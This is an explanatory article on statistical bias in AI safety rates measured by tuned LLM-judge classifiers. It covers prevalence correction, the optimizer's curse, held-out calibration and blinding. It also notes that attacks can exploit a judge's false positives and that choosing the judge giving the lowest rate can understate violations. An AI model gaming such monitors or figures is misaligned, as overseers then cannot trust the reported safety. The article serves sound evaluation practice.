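# Carrying the error of tuned classifiers into reported AI safety metrics

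## How a tuned classifier produces a safety figure

A safety rate is the share of a model's outputs that break a stated rule, such as the fraction of answers that assist a harmful request or the fraction of coding tasks in which an agent exceeds its permissions. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare attacks and defences. Often no person reads most of the outputs. A classifier (any learned filter, detector or language model that marks an item as a violation or not) labels them, and the rate is the number of items it flags divided by the number it processes. Classifiers make mistakes, and epidemiologists, who count the sick with imperfect tests, worked out decades ago how to allow for such mistakes in a count. Tuning adds another difficulty, because a classifier tends to perform better on the examples used to tune it than on new ones.

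In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic gives a harmless response rate of 96.34%, plus or minus 0.16 points, over prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The other 3.66% of responses facilitated the harm that the prompt asked for. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the new model drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI cautions that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because its graders, policies and datasets change over time.

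Machines are usually used for the count because they are cheaper and faster than people. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content that violates its policies. Replacing human reviewers with a large language model (LLM) cut the cost of labelling more than tenfold and the delay about fifteenfold. The system now processes over a million items a day.

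### What developers tune

Engineers can tune a classifier by training its weights on labelled examples. If the classifier is a general-purpose LLM (a "judge" in the literature), they can instead rewrite the prompt that defines a violation. If the classifier returns a score, someone must also choose the threshold above which it flags an item. With a lower threshold, the classifier flags more violations but also more harmless items.

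Rewriting a prompt against labelled data is a form of training, and *AutoRefine* (2026) describes it this way for judges of computer code. The prompt plays the role of the parameters, agreement with the labels is the objective, and a second LLM reads each disagreement and proposes edits. *AutoRefine* sets the threshold on the same labelled items, 125 to 127 code changes, but uses a separate validation set to choose which prompt to keep.

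Tuning a classifier can take many rounds. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers and an LLM assistant revised a judge's prompt about 50 times, comparing its results with human reviews and using some additional items as a check. Agreement rose from 0.37 to 0.55 as measured by Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two raters always agree. But κ could vary by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt, so a single good score might be largely due to luck. The researchers knew this and did not act on small changes in κ.

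### The quantities involved

The true rate, θ, which epidemiologists call prevalence, is the share of items that are violations. Here, an item counts as a violation if human annotators following a written rule would label it as one. Annotators don't always agree, though. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of temporal and linguistic weaknesses in LLM safety, the two safety experts who checked the judge reached a κ of 0.692 with each other. Correcting for the classifier's errors does not correct errors in the human labels.

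The flagged rate, p, is the share of items the classifier flags. Sensitivity, q1, is the probability that it flags a real violation. Specificity, q0, is the probability that it leaves a harmless item unflagged, so the false positive rate is 1 − q0. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same symbols but counts correct answers instead of violations.

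Sensitivity is the share of violations that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless items that it doesn't flag. It is easy to use the wrong denominator for either. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports that its judge had a false negative rate of 9.6%, which it describes as missing 1 in 10 violations, and a false positive rate of 3.7%. Both rates divide the judge's errors (26 misses and 10 false alarms) by all 270 responses checked. The judge's precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 94.4%, which implies that the sample contained about 195 violations and 75 harmless responses. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the violations and flagged about 13% of the harmless responses.

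The classifier's sensitivity and the flagged rate it is used to correct also have to be measured in the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges that check transaction agents, reports a sensitivity of about 0.2 as a share of failure patterns, but its flagged rate is a share of conversational turns. Because of this mismatch, the paper presents its corrected rates, which are three to six times the raw rate, only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

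Developers tune the classifier on a human-labelled tuning set. After finalizing it, they measure q1 and q0 on a calibration set, which also has human labels. They then compute the published rate on the reporting set, a large collection mostly without human labels. The three sets may overlap, and a team with a few hundred labels may be tempted to use the same labels twice.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

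Every flag falls either on a violation or on a harmless item. Violations make up a share θ of all items, and the classifier flags a fraction q1 of them. Harmless items make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the classifier wrongly flags a fraction 1 − q0 of those. Adding the two contributions gives

p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ).

*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for language models that take audio input, reports all the counts needed to check this. Annotators who could not see the judge's verdicts labelled 500 responses and found 186 violations. The judge flagged 183 of the 186, and also 43 of the 314 harmless responses, so its sensitivity was 98.4% and its specificity 86.3%. The sum 0.984 × 0.372 + 0.137 × 0.628 is 0.452, which matches the 45.2% of the sample that the judge flagged. The judge overstated the true rate of 37.2% by eight points, even though it missed only three violations.

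Collecting the terms in θ turns the identity into p = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The paper showed that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of prevalence. The numerator is the flagged rate minus the false positive rate, which is the expected flagged rate if every item were harmless. The denominator is how much p rises as θ goes from 0 to 1.

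That denominator is Youden's J, a standard summary of test quality. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. At J = 0 the classifier flags violations and harmless items equally often, so p carries no information about θ. The formula can also return a rate below 0 or above 1. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that this happens when no true rate could have produced the observed p with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Sampling noise can have the same effect when θ is close to 0.

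### An example with 10,000 responses

Suppose that a developer collects 10,000 responses from a model and a judge flags 600 of them. On a calibration set, the judge flags 90 of 100 violations and 6 of 200 harmless responses. The flagged rate is 6%, the estimated sensitivity 90% and the estimated specificity 97%, so the estimated true rate is

(0.06 − 0.03) / 0.87 ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4%, a little over half of the flagged rate. If the estimates are right, the 10,000 responses divide roughly as follows.

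| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 310 | 35 | 345 |
| Harmless responses | 290 | 9,365 | 9,655 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The judge wrongly flags only 3% of harmless responses, but these outnumber violations by 28 to 1, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms. The 35 missed violations affect the total much less. Pinterest's team therefore tunes its prompt to minimise false positives, subject to a constraint on sensitivity. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when one view in a thousand violates a policy, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations spurious.

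The bias changes sign at higher true rates. Lee and colleagues show that the flagged rate is right on average only when θ equals (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), which is 0.03/0.13, or about 23%, for the judge in the example. The flagged rate is too high below that point and too low above it. The same judge would overstate the violations of a fairly safe model and understate those of a very unsafe one, making the two look more alike than they are.

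Error rates of this size occur in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Some of the raw rates it corrects are around 5 to 8%, and the correction lowers a raw 5% to 2.1%. Edwards and colleagues give a similar medical example. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV, and the corrected prevalence was 2.4%.

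A third of the calibration set in the example consists of violations, about ten times their estimated share of the reporting set. This is not a problem if the violations and the harmless responses are each typical of their kind, because q1 and q0 are proportions within a true class. That reasoning does not apply when researchers choose calibration items by the judge's verdict. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sampled 100 responses that its judge had flagged and 100 that the judge had not. Annotators rejected one of the flags and found 13 violations among the unflagged responses. The paper concludes from this that its harmful-response rates are mild underestimates, but they may not be mild. If the judge flagged 5% of a model's responses and, as in the sample, 13% of the rest were violations, the true rate would be about 17%. Whether 13% is right for any particular model depends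 on where the 200 responses came from.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

Four sources of error can make the estimate of 3.4% differ from the true rate. One is the sampling of the reporting set. Another 10,000 responses from the same model and source of prompts might well produce 570 or 630 flags, which would change the estimate.

The calibration set is also a sample, and it is far smaller than the reporting set. In the example, the 3% false positive rate comes from six flags among 200 harmless responses. If the judge had flagged four of them, the estimated true rate would be 4.5%, and if it had flagged eight, the estimate would be 2.3%. Two flags in the calibration set shift the estimate about as far as a hundred in the reporting set. In the HIV survey, where the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, the standard error of the corrected prevalence was 3.7 percentage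 points, larger than the prevalence itself. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a similar case from LLM evaluation. Correction reduced the difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 after allowing for uncertainty in the error rates.

Tuning makes a classifier perform better on the tuning set than on new data from the same source, and the size of this gap is called optimism. If the developer had used the same 300 labelled responses to choose the judge's prompt or threshold, the 3% would probably be too low, and the corrected rate too high.

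The remaining source is a difference between populations. A judge's false positive rate may differ between the calibration set and the reporting set, whose responses might come from a newer model or be prompted by users trying to defeat the model's safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of LLM judges on 6,442 human-verified samples, points out that an attack's reported success may rise only because the attack exploits the judge's false positives. Edwards and colleagues state that inference is valid only if sensitivity and specificity carry over to the main study, and they regard the lack of suitable information about these two rates as perhaps the largest barrier to using the estimator.

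Statistical uncertainty comes from finite samples and shrinks as data accumulate. Systematic uncertainty comes from a wrong assumption or a miscalibrated instrument, and more data of the same kind do not remove it. If the developer in the example collected 100,000 responses and the judge flagged 6,000, the flagged rate would still be 6%, with a smaller error bar around the wrong number. Pinterest's team has this problem with its daily figures. When the quality of the labelling decisions is the limiting factor, labelling more items does not help, and the team has to revise the prompt and send items to human reviewers. Optimism does not fit neatly into either category, because it usually shrinks as the tuning set grows but does not shrink with more reporting data.

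Statisticians call q1 and q0 nuisance parameters, unknowns that affect the estimate of θ but are not of interest themselves. They judge an interval by its coverage, or how often it would contain the true value over repeated studies. In the example, a nominal 95% interval that accounts only for sampling error in the reporting set would run from about 5.5% to 6.5%. If the true rate is 3.4%, intervals built this way would almost never contain it.

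Analysts can deal with these errors in four ways. They can freeze the classifier and then measure it on labelled data that was not used to tune it. They can treat q1 and q0 as unknowns alongside θ and widen the interval to reflect uncertainty about them, either by adding up variances or by profile likelihood, which refits the nuisance parameters for each candidate value of θ. They can have people label a random sample of the reported items, then subtract the average difference between the classifier's verdict and the human label from the flagged rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Finally, they can tune and report on the same data and correct the result for the search over thresholds.

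## What goes wrong when tuning and reporting share data

Tuning a judge means trying several versions and keeping the one that agrees best with the human labels. The labels are only a sample, so each version's score can differ from its true accuracy by chance, and the top score usually includes more good luck than the rest. Reporting that score as the judge's accuracy therefore overstates how well the judge will do on new responses, and the error carries into any safety rate that relies on the score.

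### Picking the best of 20 prompts

Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of a judge's prompt and scores each on the same 100 labelled responses. Suppose also that all 20 are equally good, and each would match the human label on 85% of responses in the long run. The standard error of each score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points, so a score of 81% or 89% would not be unusual.

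If the 20 scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the largest error would average 1.87 standard errors. The winning prompt's score would then be about 6.7 points too high, at nearly 92%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 6.3 points, because scores this close to 100% have less room for upward error. The developer gains nothing by choosing this prompt, since the other 19 would do just as well on new responses.

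Each score is an unbiased estimate, and the bias comes from choosing among them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and pick the highest. On average, the estimate for the chosen option exceeds its true value. This excess grows slowly with the number of options. It is 0.85 standard errors for three equally good options and, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, about two for 30. Adding labels makes more difference, and using 400 instead of 100 would halve the excess in the example to 3.3 points.

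The error bar around the winning score is also wrong. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes the developer chose the prompt before seeing any labels. In the example, the interval lies entirely above the true 85% if the winning score is 91% or more. With 20 independent prompts this happens about two times in three, so the interval contains the true value only roughly 32% of the time.

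The bias is worst when the candidates are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the earlier paper, give revised figures showing that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. If one prompt is far better than the others, it will win whatever the noise, and its score will be nearly unbiased. But tuning probably moves towards the worst case, because after many rounds the remaining candidates are often close in quality.

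### Prompts that make the same mistakes

The assumption of independent errors is unrealistic for 20 versions of one prompt running on one model, because most of them will misjudge the same difficult responses. A response that all 20 misjudge lowers every score equally, so it doesn't affect which prompt scores highest or by how much. Luck can favor one prompt over another only on responses where their verdicts differ.

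If the errors of any two prompts have correlation ρ, the expected excess is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent. The correlation follows from how often one prompt is right and the other wrong. With 85% accuracy and independent errors, this would happen on 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of responses. If it happens on only 5%, then 1 − ρ is 0.05/0.255, or about 0.2, and the excess in the example falls from 6.7 points to 3.0.

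In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured this kind of overlap among 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. By the same formula, this much agreement would reduce the excess by a little over a third. Mania and colleagues wanted to explain why a decade of reuse had damaged the benchmark so little. When a team including one of them, Benjamin Recht, collected new test images, accuracy dropped overall, but the newer and better models still scored higher than the older ones.

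That finding is less reassuring for someone tuning a judge, because ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images and developers of judges usually have a few hundred labels. With 50,000 labels, the best of 20 equally good prompts would look only 0.3 points better than it is, even if the prompts' errors were independent.

Developers also tend to tune adaptively, looking at the results of one version before writing the next. In theory, if k classifiers are chosen without reference to the test data, the largest error on n labels is around √(log k / n). If each classifier can depend on earlier results, Mania and colleagues note that even a simple strategy can produce a bias as large as √(k/n). Going from 20 prompts to 80 raises the first quantity by about a fifth and doubles the second. The second is a worst case, and the bias for image classifiers seems to have stayed well below it. Still, a developer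 (or an LLM assistant) who reads each disagreement and edits the prompt to fix it can easily add a rule that makes the classifier match one label but is useless elsewhere.

### From the judge's accuracy to the corrected rate

In the earlier example, a judge flagged 6% of 10,000 responses. With an estimated sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 97%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gave a true rate of 3.4%. If the developer had also used the calibration labels to pick the judge's prompt, and the judge's specificity on new responses were only 96%, the formula would give 0.02 / 0.86, or 2.3%, so the published 3.4% would be almost 50% too high. This one-point overestimate of specificity is smaller than the standard error of a specificity estimated from 200 harmless responses, which is about 1.2 points. If the overestimate were three points, the true specificity would be 94%, and false alarms alone could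 account for every flag.

Overstated sensitivity has the opposite effect. A developer who believes that the judge catches more violations than it does will add too few for the ones it missed. If the sensitivity were really 80%, the corrected rate would be 3.9% and the published 3.4% would be too low. For small errors, overstating the specificity by δ0 and the sensitivity by δ1 changes the corrected rate by approximately

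[(1 − θ)δ0 − θδ1] / (q0 + q1 − 1).

In the example, overestimating the judge's specificity by one percentage point raises the corrected violation rate by 1.1 points, while overestimating its sensitivity by one point lowers the rate by only 0.04 points. The ratio between the two effects is (1 − θ)/θ, or about 28, which is also the ratio of harmless responses to violations. If the developer corrects the rate, overestimating the judge's accuracy will therefore usually make a fairly safe model look less safe than it is.

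The error changes sign when violations are common. Suppose the judge flags 80% of the responses to a strong jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. With an estimated sensitivity of 90%, the corrected rate is 88.5%. If the true sensitivity were 85%, the corrected rate would be 93.9%, so the optimistic estimate of sensitivity would make the attack look weaker, and the model safer, than they are.

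Whether tuning overstates sensitivity or specificity more depends on the labels and the goal of the tuning. The rate estimated from fewer labels is noisier, so tuning can overstate it more by chance. In a random sample of responses from a safe model, that rate would be sensitivity, because few responses are violations, and overstating it would hardly affect the corrected rate. But developers often collect extra violations for their labelled sets, and some, like Pinterest's team, tune their prompts mainly to avoid false positives. This favours prompts whose specificity the labels happen to overstate. When violations are rare, overstating specificity distorts the corrected rate more than overstating sensitivity does.

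The difference between two models' rates is less sensitive to error in the judge's specificity than either rate is. If the same judge flags 6% of one model's responses and 9% of another's, the corrected rates are 3.4% and 6.9% at a specificity of 97%, and 2.3% and 5.8% at 96%. The difference is about 3.5 percentage points in both cases, although the second model's rate rises from twice the first's to two and a half times.

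Publishing the raw flagged rate avoids the bias in the correction, because the count doesn't use the human labels. But an optimistic estimate of specificity still misleads readers about how many of the flags are false alarms. In the example, a little under half are false alarms if specificity is 97%, and about 65% are if it is 96%.

### Choosing the judge by the rate it gives

So far the developer has chosen prompts and thresholds for their agreement with human labels. Choosing them for the safety rate they produce is worse. If that rate is a raw flagged rate, the developer can lower it without relying on chance, because raising the threshold can only reduce the number of flags, and a high enough threshold reduces it to zero. Collecting more data does not limit this bias.

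The Rogan–Gladen correction removes much of that freedom, because a higher threshold also lowers the measured sensitivity and the formula adjusts for the violations that the judge now misses. The remaining freedom comes from noise. In the example, the corrected rate of 3.4% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, nearly all of it from estimating the specificity. If a developer had five equally good judges with independent errors of this size and reported the lowest corrected rate, the published figure would average about 1.9%.

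Tuning a judge for agreement with the labels favours one whose specificity is overestimated on those labels. The formula then subtracts too few false alarms, which raises the corrected rate of a fairly safe model. Choosing the judge that gives the lowest corrected rate has the opposite effect, because it favours a judge whose specificity is underestimated, and the formula subtracts too many.

A developer can let the safety rate influence the choice of judge without meaning to. If the first rate looks implausibly high, it is natural to read through the flags, find some bad ones and revise the prompt. If the rate looks about right, there is less reason to check. Stopping when the rate looks right has this effect even if every revision improved the judge.

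### Evidence from diagnostic cutoffs

Medical researchers have measured optimism in a closely related setting, diagnostic tests that return a score. A patient counts as positive above some cutoff, which works like a classifier's threshold. Researchers often pick the cutoff that maximises Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) in their own sample, then report the sensitivity and specificity from that same sample.

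In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated studies that chose a cutoff and measured its accuracy on the same data. They varied the sample size, prevalence and distribution of test results. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, the estimates were about 90% in studies of 40 people and about 86% in studies of 200. At a given sample size, the shape of the distribution made little difference.

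Simulated scores may be tidier than real ones. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) used real patients instead in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants who had both filled in the questionnaire (the PHQ-9) and had a diagnostic interview. Of these, 4,541 had major depression. When the researchers treated the pool as the whole population, the best cutoff was 8 or higher, with 80.4% sensitivity and 82.0% specificity. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and picked the best cutoff in each sample, as a small study would.

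In samples of 100 people, the "optimal" cutoff ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples gave the correct cutoff of 8. In samples of 1,000, the range was still 5 to 11. A 2021 study by some of the same researchers did the same for another questionnaire, the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, with 13,255 participants. The cutoff ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100 and from 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000, while the population optimum was 11. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the reported accuracy and the accuracy of the best cutoff in the whole population.

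| People per sample | Edinburgh scale (2021): sensitivity | Edinburgh scale: specificity | PHQ-9 (2024): sensitivity | PHQ-9: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.5 | −1.3 | +6.4 | +0.6 |
| 200 | +4.2 | −1.1 | +4.9 | −0.3 |
| 500 | +1.8 | −1.0 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | +1.4 | −1.0 | +1.8 | −0.6 |

Small samples alone do not explain these gaps. When Levis and colleagues fixed the cutoff at 8 in advance, average sensitivity and specificity stayed within one percentage point of the population values at every sample size, including 100. Estimates from individual samples still varied a great deal, but their errors were about equal in both directions.

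Most of the optimistic bias was in sensitivity because so few participants were depressed. A sample of 100 included about ten people with depression, so one or two of them could change the sensitivity by 10 or 20 percentage points.

If anything, the table understates the problem, because it compares each sample's result with the accuracy of the best cutoff in the population, and the cutoff chosen from the sample was usually worse. In samples of 100, the reported J for the PHQ-9 was 7.0 points above the best that any cutoff could achieve. The gap between the reported J and what the chosen cutoffs would achieve on new patients must be at least that large.

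The size of the effect also fits the argument about correlated errors. With ten cases and 90 non-cases, J has a standard error of about 13 points, so an excess of 7.0 points is about half a standard error. Picking the best of twenty independent, equally good cutoffs would give an average excess of 1.87 standard errors. The actual excess is smaller because neighbouring cutoffs classify nearly everyone the same way and extreme ones perform worse. Thresholds on an LLM judge's score are related in the same way. Judges with different prompts or underlying models may differ more from one another.

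This way of choosing cutoffs is common in medicine. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases. In 76% of the studies the optimal cutoff differed from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended the new cutoff for their own population. The resampling shows that chance can produce such differences within a single population, though many researchers have taken them as a sign that different groups of patients need different cutoffs. *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all* (Arredondo Montero, 2025), a narrative review, argues that reviewers often miss the problem because, when they apply QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for bias in diagnostic studies, they treat a stated threshold as proof that the researchers fixed it beforehand. The review contains no new data, so it is better evidence that reviewers make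 this mistake than of how often they make it.

Some evidence also comes from medicine, where many studies of depression screening publish accuracy only for the cutoffs that performed well in their own sample. According to Levis and colleagues, this makes published sensitivity too high for cutoffs above the standard one and too low for cutoffs below it. A plausible reason is that a high cutoff looks best in samples where the depressed participants happened to score unusually high. Choosing a judge by its safety rate is similar, since researchers pick which numbers to report based on the results, but here the bias affects a test's accuracy rather than a prevalence.

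### Tuned LLM judges

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) chose a judge's threshold in much the same way for *ObjexMT*, a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify the harmful goal behind a long conversation. The judge, GPT-4.1, rates how similar the model's answer is to the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold determines whether the answer counts as correct. Two experts labelled 300 items, and the researchers used these to test every threshold from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. They kept the threshold with the highest F1, a combined measure of precision and sensitivity. That threshold was 0.66, and its reported F1 of 0.891 comes from the same 300 items.

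That figure is probably too high, though perhaps by no more than a few points, since neighbouring thresholds differ on few items. Kim and colleagues then froze the threshold and applied it to 2,817 items per model. This keeps the comparison between models consistent, but their bootstrap intervals resample only those items. The best model's accuracy was 61.2%, and its interval of 59.4% to 63.0% doesn't account for the chance that a different set of 300 labels would have led to a different threshold. Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 also doesn't guarantee an unbiased count. At a threshold of 0.66, the judge had a precision of 0.824 and a sensitivity of 0.970, so it accepted about 18% more of the labelled items than the experts did.

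Measuring the optimism requires labels that played no part in the tuning. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) studied whether language models turn structured data into text less faithfully when the data contradict what the models have learned. An LLM judge rated faithfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers labelled 540 outputs by hand and repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to bring DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's ratings closer to their labels. They then ran the final prompt on those 540 outputs and on 108 labelled outputs held out from the tuning, with DeepSeek and with other models as the judge.

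The table gives agreement with the human labels as quadratic-weighted κ, a version of Cohen's κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Judge | Tuning sample (540) | Held-out sample (108) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

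DeepSeek's agreement fell by 0.205. No other judge's fell by more than 0.021, so the held-out outputs were not simply harder to judge. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the drop either, since repeating DeepSeek's ratings on the tuning sample changed its κ by only 0.024. Kochelka and colleagues conclude that the result suggests overfitting, which would explain why agreement fell sharply only for the judge whose mistakes had guided the revisions.

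The evidence is not conclusive. It comes from one prompt and 108 outputs, and the paper gives no interval for κ. DeepSeek matched the human score exactly on 48.1% of outputs, down from 54.8%, but chance could easily produce a drop of that size in a sample this small. DeepSeek was also the weakest judge on the tuning sample, so it may be unreliable on this task for reasons unrelated to tuning.

The choice of judge affected the study's main result. On the same outputs, DeepSeek rated texts based on false data 0.177 points lower than texts based on true data, while Kimi rated them only 0.049 points lower. Overfitting need not be the cause, because a judge can favour one experimental condition without any tuning. Compared with the human labels, Kimi's scores were 0.35 points too high on true data and 0.16 points too high on false data. That 0.19-point gap is larger than the 0.049-point effect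 found with Kimi as the judge.

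## Freezing the classifier and measuring it on held-out data

Kochelka and colleagues kept 108 labelled outputs out of the tuning, and without them they would not have noticed that their judge's agreement had fallen. Holding out labels is the most direct protection against optimistic estimates of a classifier's performance. The developer finishes all tuning, freezes the classifier, and only then measures its sensitivity and specificity, using labels that played no part in the tuning. Particle physicists have long separated tuning from measurement in this way, and most of their reasons apply to safety rates.

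### Precision and accuracy

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), physicists search for new particles among a huge number of collisions that known processes can explain, called background. They often train a neural network on simulated collisions to separate signal (the new particle) from background, and choose a score threshold. They then count the real collisions that score above it and compare the count with what background alone would produce. Colleagues usually ask what uncertainty a proposed network adds. Nachman (2019), in *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches*, answers that in most applications the network adds no uncertainty to the accuracy of the result.

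Nachman separates precision, which he also calls optimality, from accuracy, or bias. Precision depends on how well the network separates signal from background. A network that is too small, or trained on too few examples, separates them poorly, so physicists need more data to find the same particle. Accuracy depends on whether they know how the network's output is distributed for each kind of collision. Misjudging that distribution biases the result even if the network is excellent, whereas a poor network only makes the result more uncertain if they have measured its distribution correctly.

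The argument relies on the network being a fixed function once training ends. Nachman compares the network to the jet mass, a complicated function of the energies in a spray of particles. Physicists assign uncertainty to the measured energies but not to the definition of jet mass.

The same holds for the judge in the earlier example, which had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Suppose the developer instead had a judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. If the true rate were 3.4%, this judge would flag about 12% of responses instead of 6%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula would still give an estimate of about 3.4% on average. But with the same 300 calibration labels, the standard error would rise from 1.4 percentage points to about 3.5.

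Dorigo and de Castro Manzano (2020), in *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics*, treat a classifier's output as a summary statistic, a function that reduces each collision's many measurements to one or a few numbers. A classifier trained on simulations with one value of a nuisance parameter may not be the best for real data with another value. They point out that good classification and a narrow final interval are different goals. For instance, a judge's prompt with the best overall agreement may give a less precise safety rate than one with fewer false alarms. Physicists have therefore developed ways to train classifiers that account for nuisance parameters, and these methods work well with profile likelihood.

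### Three distributions

Nachman divides precision and accuracy each into a statistical part and a systematic part, using three distributions. The network learns from examples drawn from the training distribution. Physicists work out how its output behaves using a simulation that follows the prediction distribution. Real collisions follow the true distribution. For a safety rate, the tuning, calibration and reporting sets play these three roles in that order, which gives the following grid.

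| | Statistical | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: is this the best classifier? | Too few tuning examples, or bad luck in the tuning | Tuning examples unlike the reported responses, or a classifier too simple for the task |
| Accuracy: are its error rates right? | Too few calibration labels or reported responses | Calibration responses unlike the reported ones |

Training the classifier on data that differ from the true distribution makes the corrected rate less precise but does not bias it. The developer can therefore tune on synthetic responses, old data or labels from another LLM, as physicists train on simulation. Human labels are more valuable in the calibration set than in the training set, because calibration data that differ from the true distribution do bias the corrected rate.

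The grid has no separate cell for optimism because Nachman assumes that the function is fixed before anyone measures its behaviour. That assumption fails when the tuning and calibration sets share items. Fresh labels make it hold again, but they don't correct for differences between the calibration responses and the reported ones.

### Two exceptions

Physicists sometimes save computing time by using formulas that turn the network's output directly into a p-value. These formulas require the output to match the exact likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a collision is if the new particle exists than if it doesn't. A network that only approximates this ratio gives biased p-values, so here poor training does harm accuracy. Nachman's remedy is to simulate the experiment many times and observe how the output varies.

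A developer using an LLM judge could take a similar shortcut by having the judge estimate the probability that each response is a violation, then publishing the average. That figure is right only if the probabilities are right on average for the reported responses, which freezing the judge doesn't ensure. Counting the judge's flags and measuring its error rates avoids this assumption.

The other exception is a selection that depends on the data being analysed. In some proposed anomaly searches, physicists would select collisions using the same data they are analysing. A developer does something similar by reading the flags in the reporting set and rewriting the prompt to remove the mistaken ones. The new prompt may then cause fewer false alarms on the reporting set than on the calibration set. If so, the formula subtracts false alarms that the rewriting has already removed, and the corrected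 rate is too low even though the calibration labels are fresh.

### Blinding

To prevent this, physicists use blinding. According to Nachman, in most searches they design the analysis before unblinding, which means running any statistical test on the real data. Until then, they can work with simulations and with control regions, which are parts of the data that they use to estimate the background.

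For a safety rate, blinding means that the people tuning the judge see neither the reported responses nor the rate. Fresh labels alone are not enough, because a developer who dislikes the corrected rate could revise the judge and collect another calibration set. Choosing which estimate to publish would then bias the result, just as picking the judge with the lowest corrected rate does.

### A procedure for safety rates

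Together, these rules give a four-step procedure: tune, freeze, calibrate and report. During tuning, the developer can try any number of prompts, models and thresholds, and can read every example where the classifier disagrees with the labels.

The developer must freeze everything that can affect a verdict: the prompt, the threshold, the exact version of the underlying model, its sampling settings and the code that reads its answer. If a provider updates the model, the developer must calibrate again. LLM judges may also give different verdicts on the same response from one run to the next. The argument still holds because q1 and q0 can be averages over runs, but the developer must use the same settings for calibration and reporting.

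For the calibration set, the developer draws responses at random from the population that the rate will describe, and annotators label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. If violations are rare, the developer may need to add violations from elsewhere, which should be typical of those in the population. The frozen judge then labels the calibration set once. The developer next runs the judge on the reporting set, corrects the count of violations for the errors measured on the calibration set, and gives an interval that allows for sampling error in both sets.

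### What the split costs

Labels used for calibration can't be used for tuning. If the developer sets aside half of the labels for tuning, the calibration part of the standard error grows by a factor of √2. In the example, calibrating on 50 violations and 100 harmless responses instead of 100 and 200 would raise the standard error of the corrected rate from 1.4 points to 1.9.

Reusing all 300 labels might not give a worse estimate than splitting them. Suppose the developer picks the prompt with the highest specificity from 20 equally good ones. If the prompts make mostly the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.8 as in the earlier example, the chosen prompt's specificity will look about one point too high, and the corrected rate will be about 1.1 points too high. Together with the sampling error, this gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 1.7 points, slightly less than the 1.9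 from splitting. If the prompts' errors were independent, the typical error would be about 2.3 points.

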